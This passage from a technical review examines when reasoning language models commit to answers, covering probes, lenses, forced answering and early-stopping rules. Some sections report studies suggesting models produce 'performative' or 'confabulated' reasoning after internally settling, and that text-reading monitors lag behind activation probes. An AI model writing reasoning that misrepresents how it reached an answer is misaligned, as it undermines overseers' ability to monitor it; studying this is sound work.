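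They also replaced the first step with a correct conclusion, after removing any explicit statement of the answer. In a second version, they changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10. The DeepSeek-derived model reached the right answer in 94.8% of cases after the correct version and 28.5% after the altered one. Qwen3-8B did so in 71.4% and 37.0% of cases. A model that had already worked out the answer from the question should have been harder to mislead. This suggests that the early text strongly influences the answer, which is different from the hidden states already containing the answer when the reasoning starts.

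Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, combined a similarity comparison with a stopping test. They gave three models derived from DeepSeek-R1 the same mathematics problems in 11 languages. They cut each chain at regular intervals, asked for the answer and checked whether the correct answer had already appeared in the text. Their "latent reasoning score" gives credit for correct answers that hadn't:

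score = ∫ a(r) × (1 − g(r)) dr, for r from 0 to 1

Here a(r) is the accuracy when the model has a fraction r of its chain, and g(r) is the share of those correct answers that the text already contains. The table gives the scores for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters.

| Problems | English | Chinese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| AIME | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

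Early correct answers were common on easy problems in widely used languages and almost absent on hard problems. Liu and colleagues also compared hidden states across languages and found that the models' internal predictions developed in much the same way in all of them, broadly following the English pattern. The match was closest for widely used languages and for problems the model solved. Still, the chances of answering correctly from a partial chain differed greatly between languages even though the internal predictions developed in broadly similar ways.

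Liu and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning "primarily serves to surface" an answer the model has already computed. That seems too strong even for the easy problems, since accuracy in English, French and Chinese was around 20% with no reasoning and rose steadily as the models received more of the chain. The score can also count computation that is already on the page as latent reasoning. For example, if the chain so far includes "12 × 7" but not "84", and the model then answers 84, that answer counts as latent reasoning.

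A model might also answer early because it remembers the problem from its training data. Liu and colleagues tested for this and found some memorization, but early correct answers remained common enough in widely used languages that memorization didn't seem to explain them all.

### Stable answers that are wrong

Diffusion language models start from masked or random tokens and refine the whole text over many rounds, so an answer can appear before the reasoning that is supposed to lead to it. Researchers can read the current answer after every round without interrupting the model, which makes it easier to see when the answer stops changing.

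*Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs* (2026) studies diffusion models that also take images. It distinguishes the round in which the draft first shows the correct answer from commitment, which it defines as the start of an unbroken run of rounds in which the draft matches the model's final answer. A model can show the correct answer briefly and then drop it, and it can commit to a wrong answer.

Zhao, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *LOCKR*, studied how often a stable answer is wrong. They ran two diffusion models on mathematics problems for 32 rounds and checked the draft halfway through. If the answer had by then stayed the same for nine rounds, they counted it as locked in. Across five combinations of model and dataset, between 14.9% and 60.5% of all generations had locked in a wrong answer by the halfway point.

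They then tested whether the hidden states could distinguish wrong answers from right ones. To make the test hard, they paired each wrong case with a correct one that was similar on 18 visible measures, including the model's confidence and how long its answer had been stable. In one setting this gave 13,376 pairs. A classifier trained on the hidden states could still distinguish the wrong cases from the correct ones, and it did better with states from several rounds than from just one.

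Hidden states can therefore contain information about correctness that the stability of the answer doesn't reveal. But Zhao and colleagues extracted that information by training a classifier on labelled examples, not by comparing whole states. Their pairs also come from different problems, and none of the 18 measures is a direct measure of difficulty, so the classifier may have learned partly to recognize hard problems.

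When the classifier flagged a locked answer as risky, Zhao and colleagues' system masked part of the draft again, generated eight alternative continuations and chose one. This raised accuracy by 2.2 to 5.4 points. A rule that accepted stable answers would have missed those corrections.

### Stopping when the hidden states settle

A stopping rule could compare the hidden states at the ends of successive reasoning steps and end the chain once their cosine similarity has stayed above a threshold for several steps. Such a rule is attractive because it needs no labelled answers and almost no extra computation. It would be safe only if similar states meant the model had settled on an answer, and it would preserve accuracy only if that answer were usually as good as the full chain's.

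Stopping rules for diffusion models can use signals closer to the answer. The method in *LESS Is More* (2026) decides when to fix each token of the draft using three properties of the output: the model's confidence in its top choice, whether that choice has persisted over recent rounds, and how much the probabilities of the leading candidates are still changing. These properties concern the token that the model is about to fix. However, the method normally can't revise a fixed token, and Zhao and colleagues' results show how often a stable answer is wrong.

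A rule that relied on hidden states would also have that problem, and shallow features would raise its similarity scores. In the data of Sun, Dong and colleagues, late steps were about as alike in incorrect solutions as in correct ones, so a threshold on their cosine similarity would barely separate the two. In Furuya and Tanimura's results, chains with less movement between tokens were more often wrong, so a rule that stops when movement is low might cut off those chains first, including some that would have recovered.

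Mehta and Datta propose a more modest use, deciding where extra computation should go. They trained a classifier on the states at step 4 to predict whether a question's runs would vary in length. With ten runs per question, it reached an AUROC of 0.97, but this excluded the 60% of questions with intermediate variability. With three runs, it reached 0.81. When they included every question and split them at the median, the best of five feature sets scored 0.85 for Llama and 0.88 for Qwen. Questions that look unstable could then get more runs or more evidence. For stable ones, they would allow early stopping only after a separate check that the answer is valid.

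Even here, a simpler measure may do as well. The number of documents in the agent's context had an AUROC of 0.06 in the median split for both models, which becomes 0.94 when the score is reversed. Mehta and Datta don't count this as a fair comparison, because they chose the direction of the score after seeing the results. Their caution is reasonable, but choosing the direction can't move an uninformative measure's AUROC this far from 0.5. The result is still puzzling, because what appears to be the same count had almost no correlation (0.04) with variability elsewhere in their analysis.

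A similarity-based stopping rule should be tested against equally simple rules. One stops every chain after a fixed number of tokens, chosen to save the same number of tokens on average. Another stops every chain at the same step number, which controls for late steps tending to be more alike anyway. If the similarity rule is no more accurate than these, it is probably detecting how far the chain has progressed, not whether the model has its answer.

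## Decoding the answer from activations during reasoning

Decoding gives a specific answer, while a similarity score only compares two states. For example, a decoder might output "D" from a state halfway through the stratified-sampling problem, and an experimenter can mark that right or wrong. The decoder's accuracy over many problems can then be compared with guessing, which would be right 25% of the time for four equally common options. Decoding also works on one problem at a time, whereas SVCCA and CKA describe a whole dataset.

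A decoder can predict either the answer the model will eventually give or the correct answer, and these differ whenever the model gets the problem wrong. A decoder that predicts only the correct answer will not detect that a model settled early on a wrong one.

### Probes and lenses

The simplest decoder is a linear probe. For multiple-choice questions, an experimenter can build one as follows:

1. Run the model on many questions. For each, record the hidden state h of one token at one layer, and the letter the model finally chooses.
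2. Give each letter k a list of weights wₖ and a constant bₖ, and compute its score, sₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities, p(k) = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).
4. Adjust the weights until the recorded letters get high probabilities, then measure accuracy on questions that played no part in the training.

An attention probe reads many tokens at once. In its simplest form it learns one extra vector, q, which scores how useful each token's state is, and it uses those scores to take a weighted average:

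pooled state = Σₜ aₜhₜ, with aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · hₛ)

The pooled state then replaces h in step 2. If only a few tokens hold the answer, the probe can learn to give them nearly all the weight.

Vocabulary lenses use the model's own output layer instead of a trained classifier. The logit lens applies the output layer to a state from an earlier layer, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there:

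p = softmax(U · norm(h))

Here U has one row for each vocabulary token, norm rescales the state as the model would, and softmax is the conversion in step 3. Earlier layers may encode words differently from the last layer, so other lenses translate the state first. The tuned lens learns a translation for each layer. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, multiplies the state by a matrix that describes how a small change at that layer affects the end of the network, averaged over many texts. A lens scores tokens individually, so it could find "D" but not "15, 10, 20" as a unit.

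### What a probe can work out by itself

Any state that encodes the school problem's numbers contains enough information to determine the answer. A powerful enough probe could learn to do the division itself and output "D" before the model had computed the answer. A linear probe is less likely to do this, because a weighted sum can't divide one encoded number by another. An attention probe is slightly more powerful because it can also select which tokens to use.

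Researchers have two standard checks on what a probe's accuracy shows. In a control task, they give the inputs arbitrary labels, such as one random label for each word in the vocabulary, and train the same kind of probe to predict them. High accuracy means the probe can learn a mapping that the model never represented, so its accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence of what the model represents. In the other check, they train the probe on states from a model with random weights. Those states still depend on the words of the question, so the result shows how much the probe can extract from the words alone.

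### Probe, forced answer and text monitor

Boppana and colleagues trained attention probes on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). Each layer had its own probe, which predicted the letter of the model's final answer to questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. They trained the probes on prefixes of random length so that a probe would work at any point in the chain of thought. They then tested the probes on 528 other MMLU-Redux questions and, without retraining, on 157 from GPQA-Diamond.

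They compared the probe with forced answering and with a text monitor. The monitor was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the chain so far and either predicted the letter or replied "N/A". On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were far more accurate than the monitor at the start of the chain, and the monitor then caught up. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually.

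To summarize the difference, they fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy and compared the slopes:

gap measure = |average slope of probe accuracy − average slope of monitor accuracy|

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
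| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The gap measure captures only how quickly the monitor catches up with the probe, so a monitor that stayed 40 points behind throughout would score zero. The two benchmarks also differ much more for R1 than for GPT-OSS, whose score on GPQA-Diamond is still about half its score on MMLU-Redux.

The monitor's instructions probably widened the gap by making it slow to answer, since it was supposed to avoid solving the question itself and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. But it had the same instructions on both benchmarks, and forced answering, which doesn't use a probe, shows the same contrast between them. So R1 seems to have many answers to recall questions available almost immediately, but far fewer answers to hard science questions.

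Boppana and colleagues trained an identical probe on random letters, and it scored 28.24%, about chance. From this they conclude that the real probe reads out information without performing extra computation. The control can't rule out that the real probe worked out the answers itself, because even a powerful probe would learn nothing about new questions from random letters. Their results by layer are better evidence for their conclusion. R1's probes worked only from about layer 20 onwards, although the words of the question are available in earlier layers too. A small probe trained on fewer than 5,000 questions from 57 subjects is also unlikely to have learned much law or medicine. The evidence is less clear for GPT-OSS, since probes on its first few layers had some success.

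### Model size, backtracking and tokens saved

The same method was less accurate on smaller models. The four smaller models in the table are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. Each figure is the probe's accuracy averaged over all positions in a response.

| Model | Average probe accuracy on MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 55.4% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% |
| 14 billion | 71.8% |
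| 32 billion | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | 88.0% |

If a probe were at chance (28%) up to some point and perfect afterwards, an average of 88.0% would put that point about a sixth of the way through the reasoning, and an average of 55.4% would put it about three-fifths of the way through. Boppana and colleagues suggest that larger models have more of the answers stored in their weights, while smaller ones have to reason their way to them. That is plausible, but some of the trend could come from the probes. The researchers chose the training settings mainly with R1, and probes on most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model failed entirely, perhaps because training was unstable.

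They also examined moments when the model backtracked, had a sudden realization or reconsidered something. In 215 of 522 R1 chains on MMLU-Redux, the probe began with at least 90% confidence in one answer letter and never fell below that. These chains had 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096. According to the abstract, these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts, which is too strong for a roughly twofold difference. Hard questions could also cause both low confidence and more backtracking.

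Within a chain, large shifts in the probability of the leading answer were not consistently followed by reconsideration. Boppana and colleagues checked whether the model backtracked or reconsidered within ten steps of a change of at least 20 points. After such a change, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the pattern reversed between the two benchmarks, and the results changed with the number of steps in the window.

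Asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, although the probe gave one option over 90% from the start. On a question about Python 3, the probe's confidence also rose to 90% for option B, which matched the older Python 2 syntax. At step 38, R1 noticed the difference between the versions and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed with it. A rule that stopped the reasoning at 90% confidence would have returned B instead.

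The probe was well calibrated on average, meaning that its confidence was close to its actual accuracy, so stopping at high confidence usually worked. The paper's abstract mentions savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU, but in their own online summary Boppana and colleagues give lower figures:

| Model and questions | Tokens saved | Accuracy, as a share of the full chain's |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 67.7% | 96.7% |
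| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 26.1% | 98.2% |

R1 lost about one correct answer in 30 on MMLU-Redux. Its apparent gain on GPQA-Diamond amounts to roughly one question.

### Why one token was not enough

In an appendix, Boppana and colleagues report the result that matters most for similarity. They also trained linear probes on single tokens, and the best one averaged 31.85% on R1's MMLU-Redux chains, compared with 87.98% for the attention probe at the same layer. The linear probe's limited success came mostly at the end of the chain.

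They attribute this to R1 not representing its current answer at every token. If a linear probe could read the answer perfectly at some tokens and had to guess at the rest, an accuracy of 31.85% would mean that about one token in 20 held the answer in readable form. A probe that pools hundreds of tokens can find the few that hold the answer, and the model can too, because attention lets it retrieve information from earlier tokens.

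Afzal and colleagues computed their similarity scores from the last token of each prefix. If a linear probe can't decode the answer from these states, the answer probably has no consistent direction that accounts for much of their variance. It could then contribute little to cosine, SVCCA or CKA, so a high score would have to come from something else. A low score wouldn't show whether the model had its answer either, since the answer might be at an earlier token.

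Averaging the states of all tokens wouldn't solve this. If one token in 20 holds the answer, a plain average gives those tokens only a twentieth of the weight, and what all the tokens share still dominates the average. An experimenter could weight the average with the attention probe's weights instead, but anyone who has trained that probe can already read the answer and has little need for a similarity score.

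The linear probe's result has limits. Boppana and colleagues trained it with the attention probe's settings, and settings matter a great deal, since even the attention probe scored only about 25.5% with a learning rate a hundred times smaller. A linear probe might have found more if it had been better tuned, or trained only on a particular kind of token, such as the end of a sentence. R1 is also a very different model from the Llama that Afzal and colleagues studied. It would be worth training a linear probe on the exact states used to compute a similarity score, to check whether they contain the answer at all.

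### Do four options make answers look early?

Multiple-choice questions are convenient for probing because every question uses the same four labels. They could also make answers appear earlier, because the model only needs to recognize the right option, which can take less work than producing it, as in the school problem.

A probe may also succeed early because the model prefers certain letters. If a model tends to choose C when it is unsure, a probe trained to predict the model's own choice can learn this habit and score above chance even when the model hasn't formed an answer. Boppana and colleagues left the smaller models out of their GPQA-Diamond analysis because those models collapsed onto particular letters.

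GPQA-Diamond also has four options, but the probe started near chance there, so the format alone can't explain the early results on MMLU-Redux. It may still add to the effect of easy questions. An experimenter could measure its contribution by reordering the options. If the probe detects the answer rather than a habit of favoring certain letters, its prediction should change to the answer's new letter. A stricter test would be to ask the same questions without options and use a lens to look for the word that answers the question.

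### Answers in the question's own tokens

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, used lenses to look for answer words before any reasoning had begun. They had Gemma-3-4B, a small model with 34 layers, answer 400 questions step by step. For the 258 it got right, they checked every layer of every token before the first reasoning token. They counted an answer as readable if a lens ranked it first at any layer of any of those tokens.

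One example is a question about the capital of the country that contains the Sydney Opera House. At the question mark, the J-lens ranked "Canberra" first from layer 25 and the logit lens from layer 27, well before the model wrote "Australia".

A 30-token question has about 1,000 such states, so a plausible word could rank first in one of them by chance. As a control, Zahedi and colleagues ran the same search for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as Lisbon when the correct answer was Madrid.

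| Type of question | Answered correctly, out of 100 | Answer readable, logit lens | Answer readable, J-lens | Wrong answer readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: one fact | 80 | 89% | 92% | at most 5% |
| Multi-hop: two linked facts | 44 | 39% | 43% | at most 5% |
| Serial: deduction or tracking changes | 73 | 53% | 63% | at most 5% |
| Ordering: arranging objects from clues | 61 | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

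Gemma's results vary with difficulty in the same way as R1's. Gemma could often retrieve a single fact while reading the question, but the lenses showed no sign that it had solved the ordering puzzles before writing out its steps. In those puzzles, the wrong answers were easier to decode with the lenses than the right ones, probably because the puzzle text includes the objects' names.

Keeping only correct answers could inflate the figure for serial questions, some of which ask whether a statement is true or false. If a model usually replied "True", most of the answers kept would be "True", and a lens that detected this habit before the reasoning would appear to detect the answer. The control wouldn't reveal this, because "False" would rarely be readable. Reporting the results separately for true and false statements would show whether this happened.

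Zahedi and colleagues didn't edit the hidden states in this test, so they don't claim that the model used the early answers. Another of their experiments shows that being able to read information at a token doesn't mean the model uses it there. To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Gemma has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. "Texas" was readable at two tokens, "Dallas" and the final "is". When they replaced the J-lens direction for Texas with the one for California at layer 21 of "Dallas", the model answered "Sacramento". Across 40 pairs of US cities, such swaps at the city token produced the new capital 92% of the time. Swaps at the last token did so at most 8% of the time, even though the state was readable there.

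The choice of lens also affects how early an answer seems to appear. At the city token, the state was typically among the J-lens's top five words from layer 7, but among the logit lens's top five only from layer 22. The logit lens mostly detects what the model is about to write at that token, while the J-lens also detects information that later tokens will use. For the final answers in the table, the two lenses differed by only one or two layers.

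### When the internal answer and the written answer coincide

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the logit lens throughout the chain, on nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and seven benchmarks. At the end of each reasoning step, they recorded the probability that the lens gave to the correct answer's token. Above 0.3, they counted the model as committed. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text by then. Their agreement score is the share of steps at which the two labels match:

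agreement = (number of steps where "committed" and "written" are both yes or both no) / (number of steps)

The average was 61.9%. Li and colleagues infer that a model's answer is often fixed well before the model writes it, and that the model then keeps producing text that looks like deliberation.

The score is difficult to interpret. Two unrelated labels would match on 50% of steps if each were "yes" half the time, so 61.9% could be close to chance. They would match on almost every step if both were nearly always "no". This may explain why Llama 3.1 8B had an agreement of 0.779 on GPQA-Diamond. In a separate test on 40 of those questions it got none right, so at most steps the correct answer may have been in neither its states nor its text. The lens also detects only the correct answer, so a model that has settled on a wrong one counts as uncommitted.

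On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the mismatch tended to go the other way, with the written label coming before the internal one. This may be because a model that goes through the options one by one will mention the correct answer without having chosen it. The MMLU-Pro scores also split into two groups, with four models between 0.895 and 0.916 and five between 0.128 and 0.254. Qwen2.5 was in the high group at 7 and 32 billion parameters but in the low group at 14 billion, so the split looks more like a difference in how answers were written or matched than in reasoning. Still, leaving out MMLU-Pro only changes the overall average to about 64%.

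Li and colleagues report that 58.0% of the mismatches they detected were "confabulated" steps, in which the model had supposedly already settled on an answer. But a step qualifies if the labels disagree and the lens probability changes by less than 0.02, so steps where the probability stays near zero can also qualify. About 85% of confabulated steps came from chains in which the lens did not show commitment at least two steps before the written answer. In a sample of 1,704 confabulated steps, the average probability of the correct answer was 0.851 and the committed answer never changed, so early commitment does occur. But the sample covers less than 2% of all confabulated steps.

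To validate the logit lens, Li and colleagues compared it with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into another prompt and has the model describe its content. The two methods agreed on about 75% of steps. In nearly all the others, Patchscopes detected the answer and the logit lens didn't. Li and colleagues reasonably call the lens conservative, but this also means it can detect the model's commitment to an answer too late. A tuned lens agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2% of steps in four settings. This is weaker support than it seems, because the two lenses are closely related and would also agree if both nearly always failed to detect the answer.

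They then tested whether the decoded signal affected the output. They took the output layer's direction for the answer token, d (scaled to length 1), and changed the hidden state h to

h′ = h − α(h · d)d

Setting α = 1 removes the component of the state that points towards the answer token. The paper also tests α = 3, 5 and 10, and reports whichever strength changed the answer's probability most. At α = 10, the component becomes −9 times its original value, so the edit pushes the state strongly away from the answer token instead of just removing the component.

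The edit had its largest effect in the 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, on a path-finding task called ProsQA, where it changed whether the answer was correct in 11 of 20 cases. On GPQA-Diamond, no setting exceeded 10%. Some of the edited outputs broke down into endless repetitions of a word fragment, and the paper describes no comparison with a random direction of the same size. In tests by Zahedi and colleagues, the output-layer direction mainly controlled which word a token produced and was poor at changing what the model reasoned from. This suggests that the edit may only have stopped the model from writing a word, which doesn't show that the model had chosen the word early.

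Li and colleagues' tests on the text are somewhat stronger. They cut chains at a confabulated step and asked for the answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than when they cut at a random step and 2.8 points higher than when they cut at a neighbouring one. They had picked the confabulated step with the highest probability of the correct answer, so the comparison with a random step favours it. On MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, the difference from neighbouring steps was about zero. Replacing the text of a confabulated step with text from another question lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, and replacing other steps lowered it by about 2 points, so no single step mattered much.

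### Decoding whether an answer is correct

A probe can also predict whether an answer is right without identifying the answer. Afzal and colleagues' success probe did this for the final answer. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did it for the intermediate answers that reasoning models write as they try different approaches.

Researchers split each reasoning chain into chunks at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted the answer in each chunk and marked it right or wrong. A small probe predicted whether the answer was correct, using the model's last-layer state at the chunk's last token. The probe's AUROC was above 0.7 on grade-school and competition mathematics for every model tested, and above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME. In many cases a linear probe was enough.

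Zhang and colleagues' result doesn't conflict with the failure of linear probes on R1's answers. They used the state just after the model had written an answer, where information about that answer should be easiest to find. They also needed to decode only one yes-or-no property, not the answer's content.

They then moved the probe to earlier points in the chunk, before the model had written its answer. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through, 69% halfway and 79% at best. About 77% of that model's intermediate answers were correct, so always predicting "correct" would have done nearly as well as the probe at its best. The training gave extra weight to the rarer class, which can lower accuracy, so AUROC is a better measure, and it was 0.84 at the end of the chunk. But this AUROC pools answers to many problems, so it is open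 to Bulut's objection that the probe may only be ranking problems by difficulty.

The probe transferred well between similar datasets and poorly between different ones. When trained on MATH, it reached an AUROC of 0.83 on grade-school problems, almost the same as a probe trained on those problems. It reached only 0.63 on logic questions, but a probe trained on those questions reached only 0.67, so poor transfer doesn't fully explain the low score.

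Zhang and colleagues also stopped the model at the first intermediate answer that the probe rated at least 85% likely to be right. This used 24% fewer tokens than full chains, and accuracy was 88.2% rather than 88.6%. With a threshold of 80%, accuracy was 87.4%, while stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% for a similar number of tokens. The probe might do better than the fixed rule by detecting when a particular attempt has succeeded, or just by stopping sooner on easy problems. Comparing the probe's ratings of right and wrong intermediate answers to the same problem would distinguish these explanations.

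## Stopping the reasoning early and forcing an answer

A probe can read an answer from a model's activations even if the model would never give that answer. Forced answering avoids this problem because it uses a short prompt to make the model produce the answer itself.

### The 2023 version of the test

Lanham and colleagues set out the procedure in 2023, using a 175-billion-parameter chat model that predates today's reasoning models. They sampled 100 chains for each multiple-choice question, cut every chain after each sentence, and asked for the single most likely answer. The chains averaged only four sentences. If m(x) is the share of chains whose answer at fraction x already matches the final one, the study's score is the area above that curve:

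score = 1 − ∫ m(x) dx, for x from 0 to 1

A score of 0 means that the model gave its final answer at every cut, even with no chain at all.

| Task | Score | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
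| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

Across all eight tasks, the score falls almost steadily as the model's accuracy without a chain rises. It is much less closely related to how much the chain improved accuracy. On LogiQA, for example, the chain changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point. Early matches are therefore common mainly where the question is easy for the model, and on ARC Easy they are unsurprising.

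### Two sources of error

Sometimes the forcing text fails to draw out an answer the model has. Afzal and colleagues' instruction often failed this way even after 99% of the chain. A reply that doesn't match the final answer is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't have that answer yet.

The model can also compute the answer while processing the forcing text, as with the division by 20 in the school problem. To test whether their model could use extra tokens, Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest chain. Accuracy didn't improve. This reduces the concern only for that model, since newer ones seem to be better at reasoning without writing.

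Still, a model can do only a little computation in a forced reply. If it answers correctly within a few dozen tokens, not much work can have remained when its reasoning was stopped, even if its hidden state at that point didn't yet hold the answer.

### A jump in confidence

Scalena and colleagues forced an answer after every sentence in reasoning chains from GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B. The problems came from MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Each time, they closed the model's reasoning block, added the start of a sentence stating the final answer, and had the model complete it with its most probable tokens.

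Their step confidence, pᵢ, is the probability of the model's top choice for the first token of the answer after i sentences. They place a threshold halfway between the confidence with no chain, p₀, and the confidence with the full chain, pₙ:

τ = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀)

At or below τ, the model counts as having no guess. Above τ, it has a mid-guess if its answer differs from the final one, and a final-guess if the two match. The commitment boundary is the sentence that brings the largest single rise in confidence:

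i* = the i for which pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ is largest

Some invented figures for the school problem show how this works. With p₀ = 0.20 and pₙ = 0.98, the threshold is 0.59.

| Sentences so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | A | A | B | A | D | D |
| Confidence | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Rise | | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.40 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Stage | no guess | no guess | mid-guess | no guess | final-guess | final-guess |

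The boundary is the fourth sentence. (An appendix treats pᵢ as the probability of the final answer's first token instead. This matters a little, because under the main definition the largest rise could lead to a confident wrong guess.)

In GPT-OSS-20B's MATH-500 chains, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer tended to appear at one sentence rather than gradually. The position of the boundary depended more on the model than on the dataset. Gemma often reached it after 13–23% of its tokens, and GPT-OSS after 43–68%. After the boundary, confidence stayed above τ in all the chains analysed. Words such as "wait" and "but" opened sentences about as often after the boundary as before it, so they can't be used to tell whether the answer is still undecided.

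Many GPT-OSS chains went through mid-guesses, with an average probability of 0.69, before reaching the final answer. These chains averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for chains that went straight to the final answer. Chains for the same problem tended to share mid-guesses, with a median overlap of 0.71 (1 means identical sets). A confident forced answer can therefore be a predictable mistake that the model later corrects.

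Scalena and colleagues left out chains for problems the model could already answer without reasoning, and chains that raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. Their boundary therefore marks the point of commitment only in chains where reasoning helped. Including the easy problems would move the average earlier, since some of those answers were available from the start. The confidence threshold should remove most chains that end in a wrong answer, so the results provide little evidence about when models commit to mistakes.

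A boundary halfway through a chain might also just be the sentence where the model wrote down its result, and a forced answer after that point could be a copy. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, a study of five reasoning models. They too kept only problems that needed reasoning, meaning the model failed at least four times in five without it. They then deleted any step that was enough by itself to produce the correct answer, and looked for the shortest prefix from which the model still usually answered correctly.

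Even within that prefix, keeping an average of 18–31% of the steps, depending on the model and dataset, was enough to preserve the answer. So the answer doesn't necessarily depend on a step just because it comes before commitment.

### Changing numbers before and after the boundary

To test whether the text after the boundary matters, Scalena and colleagues raised or lowered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's AIME 2025 chains by between 1 and 5. In one condition, they kept the whole chain and changed only numbers after the boundary. In the other, they cut the chain off at the boundary and changed numbers in the remaining text.

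| Share of numbers changed | Same answer, changes before the boundary | Same answer, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The gap is large, but the two conditions differ in what text the model has left as well as in where the changes fall. Changes after the boundary leave everything before it intact, but when the changes come before the boundary, the later text is removed, including any place where the model restated or rechecked its result. AIME answers are whole numbers, so a random change can also alter the answer itself.

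*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that a written answer can strongly affect the results of such tests. Corrupting the last third of worked solutions to grade-school problems lowered the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by 76 points when the solutions ended with a line stating the answer, but by only 4 points without that line. A similar test had little effect on a 32-billion-parameter model, so it is unclear how strongly the finding applies to GPT-OSS-20B. A cleaner version of the boundary test would keep the whole chain in both conditions, change equally many numbers in each, and leave every statement of the answer unchanged.

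Even after the boundary, different text could still move the answer. With half of the later numbers altered, 28% of the answers changed.

### Using a probe to decide when to stop

Forcing an answer after every sentence takes too much computation to be a practical way to save tokens. Scalena and colleagues therefore trained attention probes on MATH-500 chains to predict the three stages from the hidden states at the ends of sentences. They stop the chain after k consecutive final-guess predictions. For GPT-OSS-20B on held-out MATH-500 problems, k = 1 saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the full chain's accuracy, while k = 5 saved 26% and kept 98%. Cutting every chain at the same fraction of its length did worse.

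The rule also beat fixed cuts on the other three datasets, but on ZebraLogic accuracy fell from 97% to 86% for a saving of only 6%. The 55% saving in the paper's abstract is the highest median in any setting, and the figure in the conclusion is 35%. In the main results for Gemma on MATH-500, where the median saving was 55%, the probe fired too early in 16% of chains and missed the boundary in 25%.

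During tuning, these probes always worked better with the last token's hidden state than with an average over all tokens in the recent text. For GPT-OSS and Gemma, the final layer also worked better than the middle ones. A similarity score computed from averaged states or from a middle layer may therefore miss much of the information the activations contain about whether the model has committed to an answer.

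### How much text follows the final answer

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) found that in five reasoning models, 41–52% of the reasoning tokens came after the model had reached its final answer. This can only be judged in hindsight, because nobody can know while a chain is still running that its current answer is the final one.

Their method, PUMA, has to decide without that knowledge. It uses similarity, but between the texts of successive steps instead of the model's own hidden states:

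1. A small separate model turns each step into a vector. If its cosine with the previous step's vector exceeds 0.35, the step is a candidate for stopping.
2. At a candidate, PUMA forces a trial answer and computes its confidence, which is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.
3. At the next candidate, it forces another. It stops if the first confidence was above 0.98, the two answers agree, and confidence has fallen by no more than 0.03.

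A fallback can end repetitive chains of more than 50 steps if the best trial answer had reasonably high confidence. Min and colleagues trained the small model specifically to recognize repetition, because two steps can share a topic even when the second advances the solution.

Across five models and five benchmarks, PUMA cut token use by 26.2% on average, about half to two-thirds of the reduction that the hindsight figure would allow. The table compares PUMA on Qwen3-30B with two rules that use only trial answers. Answer Convergence stops when consecutive trial answers agree, and DEER stops when the model's confidence in a trial answer is high enough.

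| Rule | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | Tokens saved, all five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 94.4% | 83.3% | 75.0% | |
| Answer Convergence | 57.0% | 0.0% | 23.1% | 90.9% |
| DEER | 94.8% | 83.3% | 73.5% | 22.4% |
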